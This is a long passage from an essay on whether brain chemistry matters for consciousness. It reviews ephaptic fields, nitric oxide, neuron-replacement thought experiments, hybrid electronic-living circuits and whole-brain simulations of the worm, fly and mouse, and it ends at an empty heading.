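The shift was also modest in single cells. A slow field of 5.9 millivolts per millimetre produced a value of only about 0.15 on a scale from 0, where spike timing is unrelated to the field's rhythm, to 1, where all spikes occur at the same point in its cycle. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* reports that the effect also depends on the type of cell. Excitatory neurons follow both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory neurons mainly follow fast ones.

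Networks can amplify these small changes. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick worked with slices of ferret cortex that alternate between activity and silence. Steady fields of 0.5 to 4 millivolts per millimetre shortened the silent periods and sped up the rhythm. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* says that a computer model could explain this by small, simultaneous voltage changes in many connected neurons. In further experiments, described in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights*, they applied field patterns recorded in living brains, and used electronics to alter the field in response to the slice's own activity. Both experiments strengthened the case that natural fields matter. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, from 2021, found that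 the tissue's own fields could influence neighbouring columns of neurons with no working synapses between them.

*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* makes the much stronger claim that fields guide neurons in two brain areas during a memory task. Its evidence is weaker than that from the slice experiments, because the researchers calculated the fields from recordings and did not change them independently. The fields and the neurons' later activity could both reflect the same earlier activity.

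Researchers have had little difficulty representing electric fields in programs. Cunha, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Ephaptic entrainment in hybrid neuronal model*, added a field's effect on firing to a simple neuron model. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, used detailed models to calculate how the inside of a cell, its membrane and the surrounding space affect one another. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* reports experiments on 37 cortical slices in fields of many strengths and frequencies, and a network of simulated spiking neurons reproduced the results quantitatively.

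A digital chip has no field that plays the same role between its parts. Neighbouring wires do influence one another electrically. Engineers design digital chips to suppress this crosstalk, but an analogue chip could use it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale rhythms, as well as cell-to-cell signals, may matter to experience, and he draws on an experiment with fruit flies. In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the flies' central brain while the flies looked at flickering objects. Rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second grew stronger during attention and synchronised with the flickering of the object a fly was attending to. By activating a reward circuit, the researchers could redirect a fly's attention to an object it had been ignoring. So brains very different from ours also coordinate large-scale activity during attention. But synapses can produce such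 rhythms too, so the experiment does not show that the electric field itself directs attention, or which details of the cells' chemistry a copy would need.

### Nitric oxide and entrenched chemistry

Nitric oxide is a small molecule that neurons make on demand, often when calcium enters through receptors at a synapse. Most transmitters act on receptors at a cell's surface, but nitric oxide passes through membranes and acts on enzymes inside. It can change the strength of synapses and widen nearby blood vessels. Cao argues that because nitric oxide acts throughout a cell, a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places.

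A program can represent the spread of nitric oxide with the equation

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − λc + s,

where c is the concentration at each point. The first term describes diffusion, the second removal by the tissue and the third production by cells. The typical distance a molecule travels before removal is √(D/λ). If D is 3,300 square micrometres per second, a commonly used value, and half the molecules disappear every five seconds, this distance is about 150 micrometres. John Wood and John Garthwaite used assumptions of this kind in 1994 to calculate that one small source could influence a region containing about 2 million synapses. Later experiments suggested that tissue can remove half the molecules within about a hundredth of a second. The distance is then only about 7 micrometres, so a single source would mostly affect its immediate surroundings.

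A grid with points 5 micrometres apart would need about 10 trillion numbers to cover a whole brain. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so nitric oxide would add little to a simulation that already included every synapse. The difficulty Cao raises is much more serious for a device that has to exchange real molecules with living cells, which matters for proposals to replace neurons one at a time.

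Cao's broader argument uses the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment. A feature is entrenched if many later features have come to depend on it. If engineers replaced nitric oxide with an electrical signal, blood vessels would no longer respond, so the engineers would need another way to control blood supply. Enzymes inside neighbouring cells would also need new triggers, and each change might require more changes. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao concludes that a system that matched all of a brain's functions in fine detail might have to be made of very similar materials.

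Entrenchment is a good reason to expect difficulty in altering one part of a working brain, but less reason to expect it in a system designed from scratch. A country cannot easily change the width of its railway tracks, because its trains, platforms and depots all depend on it, yet another country's railway may run equally well on a different width. A silicon system has no blood vessels, so it needs no substitute for nitric oxide's effect on them unless blood flow itself contributes something a mind needs. Cao can reply that blood flow and temperature affect neurons in turn. Each such loop is a reason to add variables to the copy, and experiments would have to show how many loops make a difference.

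### Spikes that may protect the cell

*Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023) develops the idea that some spikes may occur because a neuron has too much energy. Mitochondria pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy to turn ADP into ATP. A neuron that receives little input uses little ATP, so its mitochondria run short of ADP. The chain then stalls, and some electrons escape and form reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell. A quiet neuron might fire because this prevents the damage: a spike makes the neuron's pumps use ATP, which supplies more ADP and gets the chain moving again.

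Simulations support this theory, but nobody has yet measured the whole process. Chintaluri and Vogels say researchers have seen reactive oxygen rise at low energy demand in other cells, but never in neurons. Their closest evidence comes from fruit fly neurons that control sleep. In these neurons, reactive oxygen alters a potassium channel and makes the cells fire faster. They propose a direct test on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire without input. If an experimenter silences these cells with a steady current, their ATP and reactive oxygen should rise, and the cells should die sooner.

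To include metabolism in a simulated neuron, Chintaluri and Vogels use a single signal,

MS = ROS × (ATP − ATP₀),

where ROS is the level of reactive oxygen and ATP₀ is the ATP level at which the cell produces least of it. A high value pushes the neuron towards firing, and a low value holds it back. They built a network of 10,000 such neurons. When they switched off the network's external input, its activity collapsed, but the metabolic signal soon started it again.

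If the theory is right, a brain model without metabolism will get some spontaneous activity wrong. But adding one number per neuron was enough to give the simulated network this behaviour. That number does not protect the computer from anything, so someone who thinks that a mind depends on a cell's actual efforts to stay alive will say that the simulation leaves out what matters, even if it predicts every spike.

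### Simpler neurons and variable circuits

Other research suggests that much of the known detail is not needed to predict what a neuron does. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron from its synaptic inputs. The model included the neuron's dendrites and many kinds of ion channel. A network with seven layers predicted the spikes very accurately, to the nearest millisecond. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which allow a stretch of dendrite to produce its own local spikes. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

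In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with a small set of internal variables that fade at different speeds. It matched the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the seven-layer network.

Both results concern a simplified computer model that left out nitric oxide, metabolism and learning, so they cannot show whether these can safely be omitted. Both replacements also reproduce the neuron's input-output behaviour, but their internal parts need not affect one another as dendrites do. The results are good evidence that a known set of voltage equations can be compressed. Similar success with living neurons, over days of changing conditions, would be stronger evidence that the chemistry is unnecessary at this level of detail.

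Crabs and lobsters provide evidence about whole circuits. A small group of their neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. Three types of neuron fire in a fixed order, about once per second. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different ion channels and synaptic strengths. About 450,000 of them produced rhythms within the range found in living lobsters, and some of these had very different settings from one another. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder found that real animals vary too, with two- to fourfold differences in channel levels in the same neuron from different crabs.

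A copy of the circuit therefore does not need one exact set of channel strengths to produce the rhythm. But Prinz and her colleagues varied these strengths without removing the channels from the equations, so their result does not show that channels can be left out of a model.

A circuit's causal organisation also includes what it would do in other conditions, so matching its rhythm under normal conditions is not enough. In 2012 Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues heated the circuits of crabs whose rhythms were similar at normal temperatures. The rhythms broke down above about 23 °C, and in different ways in different animals. Copying one particular crab's circuit would require matching its channels closely enough to reproduce that failure, but building a working crab circuit would allow more freedom, because real crabs differ in some of their responses to heat.

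### Mechanisms below the computation

In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a computational role from the physical mechanism that fills it. For example, one neuron can excite another by releasing transmitter molecules, or by passing current directly through a channel that joins the two cells. If the second neuron responds in the same way to both, the two connections have the same computational role but different mechanisms. Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the mechanisms, which he calls subcomputational. No amount of success in predicting neurons' responses would rule this out.

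For Milinkovic and Aru, the brain's chemistry is part of its computation, so a better account of what the brain computes would include it. Block's mechanisms, by contrast, could matter to consciousness even if they made no difference to the computation. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* groups Block's proposal with biological naturalism because the proposal denies that consciousness is independent of its substrate.

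Block points out that the choice between roles and mechanisms affects which systems seem likely to be conscious. A sophisticated AI system is a better candidate than a very simple animal if roles matter most, but the reverse is true if biological mechanisms matter most, because the animal's neurons work much as ours do. He does not claim to have shown which view is correct.

The proposal is coherent, but evidence for it would be hard to find. If someone replaced a person's mechanisms without changing any computation, including the computations behind speech, the person would give the same reports as before. IIT faces the same difficulty from the unfolding argument.

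### Anaesthetics with different targets

Anaesthetics let researchers change the chemistry of a conscious brain and observe the effects. Propofol strengthens the effect of an inhibitory transmitter, ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and dexmedetomidine reduces the release of noradrenaline, a transmitter that helps keep us awake. In 2026 Adam Eisen, Earl Miller and colleagues reported that all three made activity in monkeys' cortex less stable, so it took longer to settle after a disturbance. If drugs with such different targets remove consciousness by disrupting the same large-scale activity, the level of organisation that matters for consciousness may be coarser than the molecules they act on.

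Ketamine makes this conclusion less certain. In a 2015 study by Simone Sarasso and colleagues, volunteers who became unresponsive on propofol or xenon reported no experience afterwards, whereas those on ketamine described vivid dreams. The shared instability may therefore explain why an animal stops responding, but not whether it is conscious.

Scale integration fits the volunteers' reports better. Milinkovic and other colleagues measured it using dynamical independence. It was lower under propofol and xenon than in normal waking, but ketamine sometimes preserved or increased it. Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, so the large-scale measure distinguishes two drugs that share this target. Scale integration fits sleep less well. It was high in waking and the lightest stage of sleep and low in deep sleep, as one might expect, but it was also low in REM sleep, when people often have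 vivid dreams.

These measurements also reveal little about chemistry, because they come from electrodes on the scalp, and even the finest-scale signals in the analysis combine the activity of many thousands of neurons. The anaesthetic results are limited too, because every brain in these experiments had a working metabolism. They do not show whether the right large-scale activity would be enough for consciousness in a system without one. Similarly, the fact that many different faults can stop a car by stopping its engine does not show that the engine would run without fuel.

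## Replacing neurons with electronics

An anaesthetic changes a brain's chemistry and its activity together, so it cannot show whether the chemistry would matter if the activity stayed the same. Philosophers have imagined an operation that would change the chemistry but keep the activity the same. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that each respond to inputs exactly as the old neuron did. At the end, the person has no neurons left but still talks and acts as before. Researchers have done very small versions of this operation, mostly in lobsters, crabs and slices of rodent brain.

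### Fading and dancing qualia

In 1980 Searle argued that running a program is not enough for a mind, because brains have causal powers that programs lack. In a published reply, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing a person's neurons and suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would go on talking as usual but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In another published reply, John Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer trigger one another, and a tiny, very fast demon that triggers them instead.

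In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) bases two arguments about experience on replacing neurons with chips. He defends the principle that any two systems have the same experiences if they share the same functional organisation at a grain fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. The first chip needs converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital link can replace the converters between them, leaving biochemistry only around the edge of the silicon region.

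Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The fading-qualia argument is an argument against the view that a silicon duplicate would have none.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate has a conscious person's functional organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the duplicate by many small replacements, none of which alters the organisation.
3. Along the way, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade.
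4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step, because then swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch a whole field of experience on and off.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but sincerely judges them to be vivid, although nothing has impaired her reasoning.
6. This is also very unlikely.
7. So the duplicate probably does have experience.

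Searle had described the middle of the series differently, with a patient who realises with horror that she is going blind but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for her horror. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle is unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips. Some real patients who are blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers points out that their illness has damaged their reasoning.

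The dancing-qualia argument also covers duplicates whose experiences differ from ours.

1. Suppose that the silicon duplicate sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so the experiences at some two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably.
3. Take the person at the earlier of these stages and install the next silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that selects whether the neurons or the chips drive the rest of the brain.
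4. Flipping the switch then changes her experience noticeably.
5. Both circuits do the same thing, so her judgements stay the same and she notices nothing, however often someone flips the switch.
6. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change.
7. So the duplicate probably has the same experiences as the person.

Chalmers says that both arguments rest on plausibility and are not proofs. He sees no point in performing the switch experiment, because we already know that the person would report no change. He also accepts that the second argument does not rule out very slight differences, such as a shade of red that drifts in steps too small to notice.

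### What the arguments take for granted

Both arguments are about whether a silicon duplicate of a brain would be conscious, and they assume that chips can do everything a neuron does at the relevant grain. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot do this, there are no silicon duplicates and his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only neurons, glia and the like can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

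Replacement arguments also fit some kinds of hardware better than others. In the operation, every neuron gets its own chip, as in an idealised neuromorphic device. Chalmers extends the reasoning towards a conventional computer by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one of them does all the work. He says the system would still have experiences if its causal organisation survived the change. IIT's proponents would deny that it survives, because a single worker now handles every interaction, like the processor in the 117-gate computer. Someone could therefore accept the argument for a brain made of separate chips but reject it for a brain simulation on a stored-program machine.

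### Whether the arguments beg the question

Ned Block argues that even if replacing neurons with electronics made no difference to behaviour, concluding that experience had not changed would beg the question. Godfrey-Smith (2023) more or less endorses this argument in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who infers the same experience directly from the same behaviour. Chalmers also relies on the premise that rational people are generally right about whether their experiences are vivid. But all our evidence for this premise comes from creatures with living brains, in which the mechanisms behind judgement and experience have never been separated. Someone who thinks experience depends on those mechanisms has no reason to expect the premise to hold for a patient who is half silicon. Chalmers makes this position look implausible, because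 it implies that a clear-headed person could be badly wrong about her own pain, but he does not refute it.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, questions the sixth premise of the dancing qualia argument. He does not find it absurd that introspection should miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same. Chalmers's worry about such a view is that if a change of material can alter experience unnoticed, our own experiences may be changing now without our knowing, because the molecules in our neurons change all the time. A biological naturalist can answer that replacing a protein with another of the same kind preserves a neuron's mechanism, whereas replacing the neuron with a chip does not. This distinction is principled, but she must then say which differences in mechanism matter to experience.

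### The noise band

Godfrey-Smith, influenced by Rosa Cao, has a more basic objection. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense, because two systems do the same thing only to some degree and at some level of detail. If a signal arrives a millisecond later, the brain is doing something slightly different. As chips replace neurons, these differences add up, and the person's experience could change with them, first a little and then a lot.

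When Godfrey-Smith presented this in a talk, Chalmers answered with a passage from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. It argues that neurons are noisy, so the same neuron in the same situation could produce a range of outputs. A chip only has to stay within that range, since the original neuron cannot reliably do better. Godfrey-Smith replies that use keeps changing a neuron, so comparing single operations misses how the effects accumulate.

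Invented numbers can illustrate what each of them gets right. Suppose that a neuron's spikes vary randomly around their average time with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and that a chip's spikes vary by the same amount but arrive 0.1 milliseconds late on average. Someone guessing from a single spike whether it came from the neuron or the chip would be right only about 52% of the time. In a chain of ten such chips, the average delay grows to 1 millisecond and the standard deviation to about 3.2 milliseconds, so the delay is still hard to detect. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the chain, but the standard deviation grows only as its square root, so both reach 10 milliseconds at 100 chips.

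Learning can make the difference larger. Many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken if it fires just after. Suppose two neurons fire at the same moment on average, and each pair of spikes strengthens or weakens the synapse by one unit. With the original neuron, the changes cancel out on average, and after 1,000 pairs the synapse has typically drifted by about 32 units. With the chip, which is late 54% of the time, the synapse loses about 80 units on average over the same number of pairs. This puts it outside its normal range, even though the delay is too small to detect in a single spike.

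Chalmers is right about the standard because a copy need not follow the brain's exact trajectory, as we saw with chaos. Godfrey-Smith is right that the standard has to cover months of learning as well as the next spike. Engineers could meet part of that standard by making the chip 0.1 milliseconds faster, and real neurons can keep their synapses within limits. But the engineers would have to make similar corrections for every feature that learning depends on, and the chip would have to change with use as the neuron would have.

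Failing this standard would not show that the patient loses consciousness. If the differences became large, they would probably also affect what she says, and she might complain that colours look dull. If they stayed small while her experience disappeared, she would be almost as badly mistaken about herself as in the original argument. Godfrey-Smith says his objection removes a reason to believe that the material is irrelevant but does not show that biological details matter.

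### Electronic neurons in a lobster

The experiments closest to the imagined operation use the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. In October 1999, the University of California, San Diego announced that its researchers had made an electronic neuron work within a group of 14 living neurons from a spiny lobster (UCSD 1999). They disturbed the group's rhythm by removing crucial neurons, then restored it by connecting the electronic neuron, which was built from $7.50 worth of parts. The announcement does not include measurements or how long the repaired circuit ran.

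The group's paper is Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. According to a companion paper from the same laboratory, Pinto, Varona and colleagues' *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, the electronic neuron replaced the AB neuron, one of the circuit's pacemakers, and interacted with an isolated pair of living PD neurons. The PD neurons normally fire together with the AB neuron.

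The electronic neuron's voltage, x, follows the equation

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I,

where y stands for a fast current, z for a slow one and I for a constant input, and the other letters are fixed numbers. Two more equations govern y and z. These three variables replace the many kinds of ion channel in the living cell, none of which appears individually. The circuit's components were accurate only to about 5%. The researchers also adjusted an amplifier to give the electronic signal the same shape and size as the signals of the particular neurons they connected it to.

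Pinto and colleagues then connected a version of the electronic neuron with a fourth, even slower variable to one living PD neuron. One electrode measured the living cell's voltage and another injected current proportional to the difference between the two neurons' voltages, while the electronic neuron received the opposite current. Each neuron kept its own irregular rhythm when unconnected. Connecting them made their bursts of spikes coincide, though not the individual spikes, and reversing the sign of the connection made the bursts alternate. Pairs of living neurons and pairs of electronic ones behaved in much the same way. The AB neuron and both PD neurons remained in place, so this experiment added an electronic neuron without replacing a living one.

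Pinto and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that used digital rather than analogue hardware. Gwendal Le Masson and others ran a model neuron with eight kinds of ion channel on a digital signal-processing board in a personal computer. The model replaced three types of neuron in the same stomach circuit, one type at a time, and the hybrid reproduced many features of the normal rhythm. A stored-program device can therefore stand in for a neuron in its effects on neighbouring neurons, at least under the conditions tested.

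Living neurons may also adjust to an artificial one. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a simulated neuron to the lobster circuit, using a computer to inject the currents that its synapses would have produced. With suitable settings, the extra neuron slowed the rhythm, but the living part of the circuit sped up again over the following hours. Godfrey-Smith says that a comparison of single operations leaves out this kind of change. The adjustment also suggests that tissue might compensate for some of a chip's errors.

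### Hybrid circuits and copies of mammalian neurons

Researchers have built similar hybrids with tissue from vertebrates. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Le Masson and colleagues (2002), in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, reconstructed part of this relay from living and artificial components and fed it simulated signals from the retina. When they increased the inhibitory feedback past a critical value, the circuit began to oscillate and its output no longer followed the retinal signal, as happens in sleep. The output followed the signal again when they weakened the feedback or applied noradrenaline, which acted on the living cells. Researchers build such hybrids mainly because they can set the strength of an artificial connection precisely. The experiment tested how the thalamus works and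 did not address whether electronics could replace it permanently.

A hybrid resembles the thought experiment only if signals travel both ways. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected an analogue chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, and found stable, persistent oscillations when each drove the other. The earlier *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system* (Yarom, 1991) describes a two-way connection between a neuron in a brain slice and four electronic oscillators, but Pinto and colleagues say that the living neuron sent no signals back to the oscillators.

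In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to copy particular mammalian cells. They injected 60 different patterns of current into each neuron and recorded its response, using slices of rat hippocampus, which is important for memory, and of the brainstem region that controls breathing. They then used about one second of a recording to find settings for the equations of an analogue silicon circuit, and tested whether those equations predicted the cell's voltage afterwards. They report a 94–97% match between the predicted and recorded voltages.

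The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on the average voltage error as a fraction of the full voltage range, and spikes are too brief to affect that average much. A model that missed ten spikes every second, each lasting a millisecond and rising by 100 millivolts, but was otherwise perfect, would still score about 93%. Spike timing was scored separately, on a scale where a perfect match is 100% and matches due only to chance score about zero. In the examples shown, the timing scores were only 29% and 43% for the hippocampal neuron and 56% and 71% for the breathing neuron.

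Even those scores do not show that the copies failed Chalmers' test. Abu-Hassan and colleagues note that random fluctuations shift a real neuron's spikes when it receives the same steady current again. If the hippocampal neuron matched its own earlier response only 45% of the time, a copy that scored 43% would be nearly as good as a second run of the original. The same score would be far outside the neuron's normal variation if the neuron matched itself 90% of the time. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to give the same cell the same complex inputs repeatedly and score each response against the others.

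The researchers also did not replace a neuron with a chip or connect any chip to living tissue. They calculated the predictions from the circuit's equations and tested a simpler chip separately. They injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, and left out the dendrites' active behaviour.

### Memory prostheses

In the hippocampus, signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. In 2006 Theodore Berger's group cut the fibres leaving CA3 in slices of rat hippocampus and bypassed CA3 with a chip. The chip received the signals that would have gone to CA3, used a mathematical model to compute CA3's output, and stimulated the inputs of CA1 accordingly. CA1's responses closely resembled those in intact slices. The chip replaced the function of a whole area, though only for a limited set of test signals and not in a living animal.

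In 2011 Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues moved to live rats performing a memory task. They impaired the rats' memory by disrupting the hippocampus with a drug, then restored much of their performance by stimulating CA1 with patterns that the model associated with successful trials.

Hampson's group reported the first results in people in 2018. The patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. While a patient looked at an image she would have to recognise later, the system used a model of her own CA3 and CA1 activity to choose a pattern of stimulation for CA1. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and performance on a later recognition test improved by about 35%.

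The device assisted the hippocampus rather than replacing any of it. No part of the patients' brains had been removed, CA3 and CA1 kept working, and living neurons did all the storing and recalling. The stimulation came only while the patient was studying an image. Still, the result shows that a fairly crude model, which predicts when neurons fire and leaves out their chemistry, can capture something useful about how a particular brain forms memories.

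### Artificial neurons that respond to chemicals

In most of these experiments, living and artificial cells exchanged only electrical signals, but some newer devices also exchange chemical ones. In 2022 Ting Wang, Xiaodong Chen and colleagues described an artificial neuron that detects the neurotransmitter dopamine with a carbon sensor. A memristor processes the signal, and a heater then warms a gel, which releases more dopamine. The device exchanged dopamine with living cells from a rat tumour. Unlike a neuron, which makes its own transmitter, it relied on dopamine stored in a reservoir.

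In 2025 Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported artificial neurons whose voltage, energy per spike and timing were close to those of living neurons. They built the neurons' memristors with protein filaments harvested from bacteria, which let the memristors switch at around a tenth of a volt. Chemicals in the surrounding fluid could change how readily the artificial neurons fired. The team connected one to living heart muscle cells, and it responded in real time to changes in their activity, but it did not replace any of the cells.

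These devices do some of what the converters that Chalmers imagined at the edge of the silicon region would have to do. But each handles only one or two substances, while a real neuron responds to dozens, including nitric oxide. In a reply that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block also points out that many kinds of molecule pass directly between joined neurons, and that it may be difficult or impossible to simulate all this in real time in such a small space.

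### What a larger replacement could reveal

None of the experiments tests whether electronics can support consciousness. A lobster's stomach circuit and a slice of hippocampus cannot report any experience, and few people think either has one. The epilepsy patients could report their experiences, but their brains were intact. Cochlear implants replace sensory cells of the inner ear, and people who have them hear sounds. But those cells may only supply the brain with signals, so the implants do not show that electronics could replace the neurons that the experience of hearing depends on.

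If the chips in a larger operation did everything the old neurons did, the patient's reports would stay the same whether or not her experience did. Chalmers noticed this difficulty, which also underlies the unfolding argument. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested using such operations as a test, in which a chip fails if the patient reports losing some part of her experience. Such a report would be important, but it would also show that the chip had changed what her brain did and so was not a functional duplicate.

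Researchers could learn much more about implementation from larger replacements. The San Diego team said in 1999 that its next step would be to replace the lobster's neurons one by one. If someone replaced all 14, they could warm the electronic circuit or change its inputs and see whether it failed under the same conditions as that animal's own circuit. In a mouse, researchers could replace a small patch of cortex for months while the animal learned new tasks. If the surrounding neurons stayed healthy and learned normally, the chips would probably be supplying every signal those neurons needed. If the neurons deteriorated, researchers could restore one missing chemical at a time to find out which ones a copy has to include.

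Such animals would be part silicon and part living tissue. Godfrey-Smith thinks that hybrids may raise practical ethical problems once they contain enough neural tissue, because he regards the activity of nervous systems as special. Chalmers's view implies that the proportion of living tissue would make no difference, as long as the whole system kept the same organisation.

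## Brain simulations and brain-like chips

Simulation is another way to find out what a copy of a brain can leave out, and it avoids the slow, delicate work of replacing living neurons one at a time. Researchers model every neuron in software, omit whatever details they think are unnecessary, and compare the result with a living animal.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review these attempts in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They judge this by how the model's variables affect one another, so a program could qualify whatever the processor running it was doing. Two of the five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, helped to build simulations described below.

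### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. A home computer has enough power and memory to simulate the whole network, but no one has yet emulated the worm, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

The OpenWorm project began trying to simulate the worm C. elegans in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, signals also pass from the body back to the neurons. It models 14 kinds of ion channel in 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The neurons drive a 96-muscle body, which the program simulates in real time, and the worm zigzags along a chemical gradient as a real one does.

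Zhao's team checked five of the model neurons against electrode recordings. They also compared how strongly the activity of different neurons was correlated in the model and in living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had adjusted the synapses to reproduce the worms' recorded activity, so the comparison partly measures how well the fitting worked.

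Researchers simulating the worm's nervous system had to adjust the synapses because the wiring map does not give their strengths. The map also misses some signals altogether. Randi and colleagues tested over 23,000 pairs of worm neurons by activating one and recording the other, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which no simulation of the worm includes. Neuropeptides can act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them.

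These gaps are enough to explain why the models fall short, so their failure is not yet evidence that nervous systems do something a computer cannot. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure how each one responds to its inputs. If a model included all those measurements, and the neuropeptides, and still failed, its failure would greatly strengthen the case that no single level of description is self-contained.

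### The fly

The best evidence that a coarse model can work comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues modelled the adult brain using its complete wiring diagram, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron is a single voltage that leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. The diagram gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and predictions of each neuron's transmitter indicate whether it excites or inhibits others. The researchers had to fit only the strength of a single synapse, which is the same across the whole brain. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

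Zanichelli and colleagues then tested predictions about feeding and grooming on living flies by recording neurons, silencing them and switching them on with light. They report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. Nobody could get that many right by tuning one number, so the wiring must contain much of the organisation behind these behaviours.

However, the tests mainly covered two well-studied circuits, and the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them. It has no electrical junctions, and it treats slow modulators such as dopamine as ordinary excitation. It also has no variable for hunger, although hungry flies prefer cooler surroundings than well-fed ones. A single modern graphics processor can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain these omissions.

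Researchers have also simulated the fly's body, though mostly without a fly's brain to control it. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated body that has 102 possible joint movements and walks and flies along the paths of real flies. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained by imitation and by trial and error. The model reproduces a fly's movements without reproducing their internal causes, so it is a simulation and not an emulation.

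NeuroMechFly, another simulated body, comes closer. In its 2024 version, the simulated fly follows another fly using Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly visual system, which has about 45,000 neurons wired according to electron-microscope images. Lappalainen's team trained the model only to detect motion in film clips, yet its neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions of motion, much as a real fly's neurons do. This result depended strongly on the correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

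### The mouse cortex

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the United States presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The conference paper, cited in the University of Electro-Communications' announcement (2025), reports 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 synapses per neuron. According to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the program simulates a cortex at rest, calculating ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a newer simulator, reports that the run used 145,728 computing nodes and performed about 7 quadrillion calculations per second.

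GEN's *Brain simulation* quotes Arkhipov calling the run "a technical milestone" and saying that such simulations are possible with enough computing power. Both remarks are about running the model, not how closely it matches a mouse. The model's wiring cannot be a copy of any real animal's, because the largest piece of mouse cortex anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain.

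Researchers have tested smaller models more thoroughly. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues simulated a patch of mouse visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simple ones, and compared its responses to moving stripes with recordings from living mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But in 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that the pattern of electric currents across the model's layers was wrong. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. The error therefore came from missing information about the circuit, and the computer could run the corrected version.

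### Human-scale runs

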